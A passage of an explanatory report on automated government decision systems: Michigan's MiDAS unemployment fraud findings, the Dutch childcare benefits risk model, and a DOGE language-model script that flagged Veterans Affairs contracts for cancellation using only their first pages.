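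The rate also cannot show how much fraud MiDAS missed, or whether its cross-match was a good way to choose cases. If most flagged people had been overpaid, the cross-match may have been useful for deciding whom to investigate. Lawson similarly saw nothing inherently wrong with using averaged wages to investigate an overpayment, but thought a fraud finding based on them alone was neither fair nor impartial.

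The 93% measures how rarely the findings were supported by evidence of fraud when someone asked for it, which is the relevant test for a determination that carried a fourfold penalty.

### Findings that staff had handled

The state then turned to about 28,000 findings that had involved staff to some extent. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

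In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The Department of Labor had disallowed this practice, so the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, it had received information after the decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment. Appeal judges had sent back the remaining 0.5%. Staff, like the program, had therefore often lacked weekly earnings figures, and the cases in which the agency reached the claimant suggest that asking again could sometimes have settled the matter.

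The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the program had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that the program had referred to an investigator.

| Findings re-examined | Number | Share reversed |
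|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically, 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, position in May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Resolved by the program, final result | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final result | 22,589 | 44% |

The best final figure for the error rate in findings with human involvement is 44%, although the state had evidently regrouped the cases, because 22,589 is well short of 28,000. If the 40,195 cases include all 22,427 automatic findings from 2016, the state reversed about 74% of the other 17,768. The 93% rate therefore applies to the worst part of the caseload, and 85% is the better figure for everything the program resolved.

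The difference between 85% and 44% does not measure how much investigators helped, because the program did not refer cases at random, and those it passed on may have had better evidence to begin with. Human involvement could also be slight. Staff could make fraud determinations themselves, but Lawson found that they used the same logic trees. In one case an employee typed in a man's old handwritten answers and opened the investigation, which the system closed about four hours later.

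The state's counts of automatic decisions do not agree. It told the court that only about 14.8% of all the findings potentially came from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication, but according to its own final review, the program had resolved 64% of the findings that nobody appealed. The count depends heavily on whether a decision is classed as human because an employee opened the case or because an employee decided it.

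### The Auditor General's findings on appeals and notices

On 5 February 2016, the Michigan Office of the Auditor General reported in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* that judges had upheld the agency in 8% of fraud appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*. They had upheld it in 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. The other 92% of fraud appeals included decisions that judges had modified or sent back as well as those they had reversed, so the figure does not show how many claimants were innocent. People with strong cases may also have been more likely to appeal.

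Appeals corrected few of the errors. Judges or other appeal bodies resolved 4,955 of the fraud findings from the period, about one in 14, while nobody appealed 62,784. The appeals system was still overloaded, with a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015.

In a report of 21 April 2016 on what happened before an appeal, the Auditor General found that the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information, and to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind an accusation. The office classed this as a material condition, its most serious category. It put the agency's handling of undeliverable mail in a lower category, even though claimants who never received a notice could not read the explanation in it.

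### Why Michigan automated fraud findings

The 2008 recession pushed unemployment in Michigan to a peak of 15.3%, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, adds that the Auditor General had found around this time that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency therefore had good reason to look harder for fraud, but it also wanted to do so with fewer people. The state laid off many of its staff in favour of automated processing, according to Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, in the case study *Automated Stategraft*.

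The tender required the system to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and to issue a decision on the existing information when someone did not answer a questionnaire. Lawson's later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, quotes this wording. CSG had helped write the tender and had recommended automation as a way to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the consequences too punitive. That reluctance may have let some cheats off, but it also reflected the harm a wrong finding would do to the claimant, which the logic trees did not take into account.

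The agency followed CSG's advice to average earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures, but not its advice to make clear on the questionnaire that the matter was fraud and to state the sums at risk. Lawson thought the old system had done better on these points, because its notices gave specific facts and it required staff to use discretion.

The case that Michigan did this for the money rests mostly on what happened afterwards. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took US$10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The federal government also paid states extra for heavy workloads, and Michigan received US$10.9 million of the US$29 million paid to all states in the first quarter of 2015, according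 to FOX 17's *Is the UIA raking in millions of federal dollars it doesn't deserve?* (2015). These figures show that false findings brought in money at first, so nothing in the agency's accounts would have alerted it to the problem, but they cannot prove that anyone wanted false findings.

### Warnings from spring 2014, and no explanation

Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, argued that "the drumbeat was loud in April of 2014" and that the agency should have stopped the automatic findings then. Within weeks of Kester's appeal decision, which on its own might have looked like an accident, CSG had told the agency that the documents behind converted cases were often missing. The agency already had staff working on those cases. The automatic findings continued for another 15 months.

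Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud, because findings needed substantial evidence, and that his advice went "unheeded". It is unclear whether he gave it to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, to her predecessor, or to both. Moffett-Massey testified that she knew of no real problems with MiDAS. She had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

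In September 2015 a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She still defended the practice, replying that staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The department's report that November found that the agency had broken federal law. Among other violations, the agency had decided that people deliberately lied without having staff assess their credibility, and it had based some overpayments on averaged wages.

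The state reassigned Moffett-Massey in January 2017, after the 93% figure became public. Wanda Stokes, who oversaw the agency by then, would not say whether the system was faulty or the state had misused it. Her spokesman called the Free Press's question about data conversion "very technical" and said he hoped to have an answer by the end of the day, but never gave one. Without that answer, nobody outside the agency can tell how many findings came from lost records and how many from averaging, silence or a ticked box.

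### Lawsuits over state and vendor liability

Claimants first sued state officials in federal court in April 2015. In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review its fraud findings, which led to the wider review of 62,784 cases. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases*. In August, the state said it was refunding US$20.8 million.

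Cahoo and the other four plaintiffs also wanted damages, including from CSG and FAST Enterprises, the companies that built MiDAS. Lawson refused in December 2020 to let them represent everyone affected, because the system had failed people in different ways, sending some confusing notices, sending others none, and averaging the wages of others. In 2021 he allowed claims against both companies to continue. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law then prohibited automatic findings. Lawson answered that Michigan law already required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and that a computer program was not a representative.

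In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court in 2023 gave the officials Moffett-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court noted that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost current benefits. Each had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had held that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The claims against the two companies were still pending.

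Bauserman, a separate class action against the agency in state court, survived a dismissal by the Michigan Court of Appeals. In January 2024 the Court of Claims approved a settlement of US$20 million for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly US$6,700 each before any legal costs. Kohl reports that the agency still treated findings as final if people had missed the 30-day limit, and was still taking money from some of them. The legislature has since cut the fourfold penalty to an amount equal to the overpayment.

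### The system that replaced it

After August 2015 the agency kept MiDAS but said trained staff now decided every fraud case. John Philo, whose legal centre represented claimants, disputed this in Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016). He described dozens of hearings at which the official who had signed the finding could not identify any basis for it.

The state eventually hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement, at an estimated cost of US$78 million. It had hoped to have the new system, called MiUI, in use by 2025, but Briscoe (2026) reported in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that it started on 9 November 2026. Officials say that automating routine steps will let staff give more attention to complex claims. Claimants now report every week instead of every two weeks, but their reports do not supply the employer's weekly figures, which MiDAS often lacked.

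*Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the agency closed its online, telephone and office services for a week while staff moved historical and current claimant records into MiUI. Records such as Kester's seem to have gone missing during the 2013 move. Sending complex claims to staff would not by itself protect someone in his position, because a program with no sign that a record ever existed can treat the claim as routine.

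## The Dutch benefits risk model: scores passed to officials without reasons

Robodebt and MiDAS could raise a debt or find fraud without an official examining the case. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 that only selected applications for staff to examine, and a member of staff made each decision. This approach, called risk selection, is safer on paper. Unlike the Australian and Michigan programs, the Dutch model learned from past cases, so it was AI in the usual sense, though of a simple statistical kind.

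The Dutch benefits risk model became notorious as part of the toeslagenaffaire, the childcare benefits scandal in which the state wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters. People still disagree about how much of that harm the model caused.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands covers part of the cost of registered childcare for working or studying parents. Under the scheme introduced in 2005, low-income parents could receive up to 96% of their costs and high-income parents about a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, paid in advance and calculated the final entitlement later, so parents could owe money even when nobody had done anything wrong.

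The worst damage came from how strictly officials applied the rules. If a parent had not paid a small part of her own share, or a signature was missing from the childcare contract, officials could cancel the whole award and demand all of it back. Suppose a year's care cost €15,000 and a mother received €14,400, leaving her to pay €600. If she paid only €500, she could owe the full €14,400. Some families lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

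The risk model was only one of the ways parents came under scrutiny. Investigators looked into childcare providers they suspected of fraud and then checked the parents who used them. Staff also ran a check called "high award, high risk", which picked out anyone claiming more than €20,000 a year. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of a lower house inquiry into fraud policy, traces this check to the supervision of value added tax. Parents on low incomes received the largest awards, so in childcare benefit the check picked out the poorest families.

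### How the model scored a draft award

Each month, before payments went out, the agency's computer system drafted an award for every recipient. The risk model scored each draft award of childcare benefit or rent benefit (a subsidy for tenants) from 0 to 1. The junior finance minister responsible for benefits, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), explained this to parliament on 26 November, a month after Amnesty published its report.

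To build the model, staff gave a program thousands of applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect, together with a list of possible indicators. The program identified which indicators were associated with incorrect applications, and at what values. For example, if parents who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare had made more mistakes, it could set a cut-off there and raise the score of anyone beyond it. Indicators that separated correct from incorrect applications more clearly counted for more. An indicator could also lower the score.

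For childcare benefit, the indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the type of care, and whether the applicant had a partner. A small parental contribution often raised the score considerably, and under the scheme people with low incomes have small contributions. The rent model's indicators included the rent, the floor area and who else lived in the home. The parliamentary inquiry also lists the number of times a tenant had moved and whether the rent was divisible by ten.

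The program weighed these indicators in combination. Two people registered at one address might be a mother and child or two adults without children, so the program assessed the number of residents together with the number of children. As a result, the ministry could not later say how much any one indicator had added to a person's score.

Most scores were very low, with a mean of 0.05 and more than 90% of applications below 0.2. The agency had no fixed threshold for checking applications. It started with the highest scores and went as far down the list as staff time allowed, leaving out unchanged awards, recently checked applications and those already under objection. The same application might therefore go through in one month and wait in another, depending on staffing and on everyone else's scores.

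Selection delayed payments before any official had opened the file. New applicants waited one to several months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. The agency had a sensible reason to check at this point, since an error caught early could not grow into a large debt by the end of the year.

### Nationality and the age of a citizen number

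One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. Everyone without Dutch nationality got a higher score, although foreigners living legally in the country are entitled to the benefits. The agency included the indicator partly because of a scandal over benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications. A deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013, concluding that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

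The model gave less weight to the nationality indicator as it received more correct applications from foreigners. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it had been discriminatory, and in 2021 imposed a €2.75 million fine for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

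Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, carried some of the same information, because a number issued long after its holder's birth usually belongs to an immigrant. The agency's documentation stated that the indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. The ministry drew attention to this only in April 2022, when the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) reported an analysis of about 79,000 people whose applications staff had handled after the model selected them.

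Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented in the highest-risk group. Those selected typically scored high on many indicators at once, and most would probably still have been in that group if one of their characteristics had been different. Nationality alone could not get an application selected, and deleting the nationality question would not have made the selection much less skewed.

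### Officials who did not know why they had the case

The officials who received the selected applications knew neither the score nor the reason for selection. They checked each application against the legal requirements, asked for documents if something looked wrong, and decided.

One argument for hiding the score is that an official who sees 0.95 beside a name may start looking for ways to justify it. Hiding the reasons also kept the nationality indicator from officials, although the data protection authority found that staff could see an applicant's nationality in the main system and looked at it when handling selected cases.

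Officials who received a score without a reason did not know what to look for. If the model had flagged a mother because her nursery was 12 kilometres away, a phone call might have established that it was next to her office. Without the reason, officials' requests varied from a few documents to complete proof covering a long period. The mother could not answer the suspicion either, because the official writing to her did not know what it was. Amnesty International found that parents who asked which information was wrong often got no answer. Officials also could not tell the analysts when an indicator was misleading, and in 2021 the ministry named better feedback between the two groups as a lesson.

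The agency's next design gave officials the reasons. In a 2021 test on 500 rent benefit applications, the agency selected cases using simple indicators with no learned weights, such as a tenant changing the declared rent three times in quick succession. Officials told applicants why they had been selected.

Many decisions under the old model were based on missing or incomplete replies from parents. The agency's study of the files, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), sampled 100 childcare cases that the model had selected and in which officials had then stopped the benefit. Officials had asked 92 of these parents for information, and 88 replied incompletely or not at all. Only six of the 88 were sent a reminder, although the law required a reminder and a further waiting period before officials could stop a payment. The agency also sometimes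 lost documents that parents had sent. Human review was supposed to supply the required facts, but in these cases officials usually decided without them.

### From errors to suspected fraud

The agency intended the model to find applications likely to contain errors. In early 2013 it was planning a pilot with the consultancy Deloitte, which presented its approach on 12 April. On 21 April a television report of benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria caused a political outcry. Four days later, the heads of the tax authority and the benefits agency decided to introduce the model sooner than planned. Staff developed, tested and started using it between 27 and 30 April. They did not write a functional design or assess the risks to personal data. That year the government counted the model among its measures against benefit fraud.

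The training data also mixed up error and fraud. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) disclosed in a second letter, on 8 December, that the first examples included cases from the forerunner of the agency's register of fraud signals. Staff had checked and corrected these cases, but the cases had come to their attention because somebody suspected fraud. About half of the people in the register were also on a watch list, so officials checked every new application or change those people made. The results of those checks went back into the training data.

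The model learned which applications resembled those that officials had corrected, at a time when officials were scrutinizing most closely the people they already suspected. An "incorrect" application could be a deliberate fraud or a parent's €100 shortfall. Staff also checked some randomly chosen applications, which should have reduced the distortion, but the inquiry could not establish by how much because the ministry supplied training data for only two years and no output from the model.

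The ministry maintains that staff checked each indicator for a statistical link with incorrect applications in 2013 and never used any that lacked one. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the indicators for validity and reliability, and that they had no statistically supported value for estimating the risk of fraud. Both could be right, since an indicator may correlate with past corrections without being evidence of intent to defraud.

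By 2016 the scores had spread to other uses. Deloitte warned in 2016 that they were playing a growing part in one-off checks, even though staff did not understand them well and the agency was not retraining the model regularly. The agency's screening team, which assessed reports of organised abuse, added scores to its files and could pass them to fraud teams. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that such investigations did not use the model, but it had to correct this four months later.

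The accounting firm PwC then traced what it could of this wider use, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) reported the results. Scores were a stated reason for one investigation of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. The agency also put forward 107 addresses for joint inspections with other authorities at least partly because of the scores, including 56 for which the score was the only reason. Benefits changed at 11 of the 107 addresses. These small numbers are incomplete because nobody had recorded one-off requests for scores within the agency.

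Officials could also label a person as showing "intent or gross negligence", which could prevent them from getting a repayment plan they could afford. At times a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label, so officials were using the size of the debt as a proxy for the person's state of mind. They applied the label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected (12%), but to under 1% of the rent applications.

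### What happened to the selected applications

Figures published in January 2024 show that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. They also raised almost 6,000 awards.

Officials corrected two-thirds of the applications the model selected, but that figure alone does not show that the model was accurate. Many corrections were no doubt right, for example where a tenant's home did not qualify for rent benefit. However, officials could also correct an award because a parent had not replied, and then give the model that result as an example of an incorrect application. In Robodebt, too, the department counted unanswered letters as successes. To judge the model, one would also need to know how often officials corrected applications chosen at random.

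People formally objected in about 3,700 cases, or 4%, and took 334 to court. In the agency's sample, officials granted 65 of the 102 objections and requests for revision from people whom the model had selected. Like Michigan's appeal figures, this 64% reversal rate covers only people who contested the decision. Parents in the sample often had not answered even the first letter.

The selected applications came from slightly more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom (7%) have been recognized as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. That share does not measure how many people the model's selections harmed, because the recovery scheme is for parents affected by the scandal and most of the selected applications were for rent benefit. Even for recognized parents, another check may have caused the losses rather than the model's selection.

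The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding but said nobody could give a reliable figure without reassessing every file.

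### Whether selected cases fared worse

The agency's 2024 study examined whether officials had treated applications selected by the model more harshly than those from other checks. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 files, half from the model and half from comparison groups, and recorded what officials had done without judging whether it was right. A professor of social psychology and a professor of statistics oversaw the design and results.

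For each benefit, the sample had 600 files from the model and 600 from another check. Each set contained 100 files in each of six categories: benefit stopped, reduced by at least 45%, reduced by less, unchanged, raised, and recognised victims. For childcare benefit, the other check was the "high award, high risk" check. For rent benefit, it covered people whose later changes went to staff automatically because an official had previously flagged them.

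| What officials did | Childcare, model | Childcare, comparison | Rent, model | Rent, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote asking for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 | 423 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| Got no reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 | 186 of 423 | 7 of 12 |
| Then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 | 44 of 186 | 4 of 7 |
| Telephoned the person or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 | 44 of 600 | 6 of 600 |
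| Flagged the person for future checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 | 214 of 600 | 90 of 600 |
| Entered the person in the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 | 11 of 600 | 10 of 600 |

The study found no sign that officials treated parents selected by the model more harshly. Officials sent them more reminders than they sent the comparison group, and entered slightly fewer of them in the fraud register. Among childcare files outside the category reserved for recognised victims, 146 of 500 from the model and 145 of 500 from the other check belonged to parents who had gained recognition.

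The rent comparison is of little use. The agency had often just checked the people in that group, so officials seldom asked them for anything, and the study judged the group unsuitable. Most of the gap in the study's headline figure for telephone contact, 140 files against 83, comes from these rent files.

The flags for future checks are harder to reconcile with the study's conclusion. Once a person was flagged, every later change went to an official. In childcare cases, officials flagged 233 people selected by the model and 186 in the comparison group, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. Where officials had stopped the benefit, they flagged 91 of 100 people selected by the model and 51 of 100 in the comparison group. The study gave this less weight because a flag seldom led to a new request for evidence.

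The study selected both groups to have the same numbers of stopped, reduced and unchanged awards, so it could not show whether the model's cases ended in a stopped benefit more often. It also did not compare the labels of intent or gross negligence. The comparison group for childcare had also been through a strict check, which in practice targeted poor families. The results support the narrower conclusion that officials mostly gave the model's cases the same treatment as others under intensive supervision, and that treatment could be very harsh.

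### Three explanations of the harm

Amnesty International described the model as a discriminatory black box with a self-learning algorithm, and called its use racial profiling. The nationality indicator, the data protection authority's ruling and the make-up of the selected group are strong evidence of discrimination. The model was also a black box, since neither officials nor applicants could see why it had chosen a case. Amnesty's description of the program as changing independently is less convincing, because staff chose the indicators and supplied the examples, and Deloitte found that the model had at one stage gone months without retraining. Amnesty did not claim that all the harm came from the model.

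The ministry defended the model by saying that staff made every decision. That was formally correct, and an official could clear a case or even raise the award, but the model determined whose payment was delayed and who had to produce evidence. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën conceded in December 2021 that people with the highest scores were more likely to face a large correction, because officials then applied the law too strictly.

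The parliamentary inquiry counted deficient risk selection as one of several failings. The English summary of the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) blames all three branches of government, which were "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens". Parliament passed flawed laws that made recipients responsible for complicated information and treated their mistakes as fraud. Administrative courts knew of the devastating results and failed to protect people. Budget cuts and financial incentives encouraged agencies to look for more fraud, even where there was none.

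The explanation that best fits the evidence is that most of the severity came from the rules and the officials' working methods, since parents whom the model selected and parents from the "high award, high risk" check received broadly similar treatment. The discrimination that Amnesty identified was still a separate harm, because the model helped determine who would face that severity. The inquiry lacked the records to reconstruct how the model had worked, so it could not measure how much of the harm came from this discrimination.

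### What a better model could have prevented

A more accurate model would have made fewer people wait for checks that ended without a cut. If officials left 30% to 40% of the selected applications unreduced, between about 28,000 and 37,000 applications waited for such a check. A selection less skewed towards foreigners and single parents on low incomes was also worth having, and Amsterdam later tried to build one for welfare applications.

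A more accurate model would have helped much less with the repayments. The parent who was €100 short had made a real mistake, so a model that predicted mistakes perfectly would have selected her, and the official could then have cancelled the whole €14,400. While that practice lasted, more families could have had to repay everything with a more accurate model. The remedy was to make the repayment proportionate to the mistake, which a risk score could not do.

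A better model would not have helped most of the victims either. The government had compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021, according to figures that Amnesty International cited, and the total has since grown. The model had selected the applications of 5,500 recognised victims, at most about three in ten, and for some of them the selection may have had nothing to do with their losses.

The agency might have achieved more by using the model to decide whom to telephone before a small error became a year's debt, which was close to the original purpose. This would mainly have required enough staff with time to call and the authority to correct a mistake without cancelling the award. In November 2019 the agency stopped using the model because it needed its staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model permanently in July 2020 because the model did not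 meet data protection requirements.

### Compensation and new findings since 2025

The government is still compensating parents. By the end of 2025 it had completed nearly all the full assessments of their cases, according to the ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), available on 1848.nl. Parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation can claim further damages through an online government portal or through SGH, a foundation that works out the damage from the parent's own account.

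Four in five parents choose the foundation, although it takes about three times as long as the portal, which can make an offer within a month. In September 2026 the foundation was completing around 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of an offer to every eligible parent by the end of 2027, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported. By October the government expected to miss the target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

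The NRC investigation suggests that recognising people as victims too readily contributed to the delay in helping actual victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings that many recipients of €30,000 or more were not victims. The cabinet does not plan to reclaim the money. If NRC is right, officials accepted too little proof when compensating parents, after demanding too much in the original scandal.

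Some parents still cannot find out how the agency classified them. In an interim ruling on 25 November 2026, the Council of State, the highest administrative court in these disputes, held that the agency must supply more information when it refuses compensation to parents who suspect it wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026). By the end of 2024, the agency had not decided whether selection by the model should itself entitle anyone to compensation. Amnesty had demanded compensation for people selected partly because of their nationality.

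Since 2022 the agency has used another algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them after the algorithm found them. In May 2025 the Court of Audit found serious flaws and warned that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

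## Contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs: an old model shown the first pages

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for more than nine million veterans. It pays private companies for much of its work, from nursing home care to internet service. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a script that used a large language model to look for contracts the department could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran for President Trump.

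MiDAS and the Dutch risk model could use only facts that somebody had already entered as data. A language model can process the full text of a document, but Lavingia's script gave it only the first few pages of each contract.

Most of what the public knows about the script comes from ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (June 2025) and a companion article on the instructions Lavingia gave the model. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, a source gave the reporters the code and some of its results. Lavingia had also posted a version of the script publicly on GitHub, and he explained it to the reporters after DOGE dismissed him in May. Outsiders could therefore read the exact instructions and some of the answers, whereas the Dutch parliamentary inquiry never received any output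 from the benefits model.

### The script, step by step

For each contract, the script did the following:

1. It kept the first 10,000 characters of the text and discarded the rest.
2. It sent those characters to the model and asked for ten details, including a description of the work, the supplier's name, the total value and the name of the contracting officer. If the model could not find a detail, it was supposed to write "Not found".
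3. It sent the same 10,000 characters again with a list of criteria, and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancellable.

Lavingia then put the munchable contracts at the top of a list, with the others below, and gave the list to the department's staff.

The criteria sorted contracts by how closely they related to patient care. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was necessary consultants whose work the department could not take over. The model was supposed to spare both and mark as munchable anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", anything employees could easily do themselves, and anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the Trump administration wanted to end across the government. Lavingia also asked it to be more aggressive about umbrella contracts, under which an agency places orders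 as it needs them, unless they were for core medical services or for processing benefits.

### Five per cent of a long contract

Suppose a contract runs to 200,000 characters, or roughly 125 pages. The script keeps only the first 10,000 characters, about six pages or 5% of the text. If page 40 requires the supplier to inspect the hoists that lift paralysed patients out of bed, the model never receives that requirement. The second request doesn't supply it either, because it contains the same six pages. A contract of 10,000 characters would be sent in full and one of 20,000 would lose half its text, so the model received the smallest share of the longest contracts.

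ProPublica found that the opening pages contained only sparse summary information. It estimated that 10,000 characters is about 2,500 words, but that figure is closer to the number of tokens. In ordinary English, 10,000 characters is perhaps 1,700 words.

Lavingia's code cut the text to its first 10,000 characters (`text[:10000]`) before sending it to the model, according to a note beside that instruction, to stay within token limits. Experts ProPublica consulted found this puzzling because OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model.

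The model's age only partly explains why the contracts were cut. A program can divide a 200,000-character contract into 20 pieces, ask the model what the supplier has to do in each piece, and then ask for a judgment based on the 20 answers. That takes 21 requests per contract instead of two. It is slower and may lose some detail, but it covers every page. With fewer requests, the program could have improved the review by searching each contract for the section that describes the work and sending that section first.

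A current model needs no such workaround. At the US$8 per million tokens quoted earlier for one of them, reading a 200,000-character contract once costs about 40 cents. The department says it has 76,000 contracts, and reading that many at this length would cost around US$30,000.

### US$34 million each

The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It also valued about 1,100 contracts at US$34 million each, though some were worth as little as US$35,000.

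ProPublica traced some of the wrong values to outdated versions of the contracts and others to the model picking an irrelevant number from the page. Asking the model for contract values was unnecessary, because public databases such as USASpending already held the correct ones. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the US Treasury under President Obama, said that DOGE was "looking for information where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". Lavingia could have found the correct values just as easily by looking up the contract numbers.

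Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. At US$34 million each, 1,100 contracts would total US$37.4 billion. In the New York Times article *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine put the total value of the department's contracts at US$67 billion, so about one contract in 70 would have accounted for more than half the money.

Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that department staff later corrected them. Staff may well have corrected his list, but the department's own figures had similar errors. In May 2025 it told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than US$21 billion. The department's inspector general, who audits it independently, later found that the true value was just over US$74 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). The department's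 tracking dashboard had miscalculated the values, and the officials who compiled the lists did not know contracting terminology.

### A contract with every field "not found"

One contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients at VA medical centres, including three in Maryland. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model returned "not found" for every detail, including what the contract was for. It then marked the contract as munchable, citing a lack of "evidence that it involves essential medical procedures" and assuming it was for administrative services.

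The model produced a judgment without any of the details, either because the opening pages did not contain them or because the program failed to read them. MiDAS similarly treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Lavingia's criteria allowed three answers: munchable, not munchable, and "N/A", which he reserved for modifications to existing contracts. They included no answer for a contract the model could not identify.

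This was among the easiest failures to prevent. Ordinary code could have checked whether the description field contained "not found" and, if so, sent the contract to a person instead of asking the model for a verdict. That check works equally well with an old model.

Lavingia had told the model to spare "maintenance of critical medical equipment". That instruction would probably have been enough to spare the lift contract if the model had received the sentence about safety devices.

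### What counts as direct patient care

ProPublica found that nearly every justification the model gave included some form of the phrase "direct patient care". Lavingia had given examples of such care, including physical examinations, medication and the supply of wheelchairs, but had not explained which supporting services a hospital cannot do without. The model marked several contracts for office internet service as munchable on the grounds that the service was several layers removed from patients and the department could probably provide it itself. It also marked a core part of the department's own purchasing system as munchable.

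Some of the instructions conflicted. Lavingia told the model to cancel "healthcare technology management", the usual American term for looking after a hospital's medical equipment, but also to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment. A contract to service heart monitors could fall under either instruction, and the model had no basis for choosing between them.

Other items on the list of cancellable services sound harmless to cut if the reader does not know the vocabulary. "Case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" describes the routine work of a cancer registry, which records how patients were treated and what became of them. ProPublica reported that hospital staff warned their superiors about cancelled registry contracts, one of which DOGE had marked "for immediate termination", though the script may not have been what singled it out. The list also included support for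 the PACT Act, a 2022 law that extended care and benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, so the department would have had to do that work some other way.

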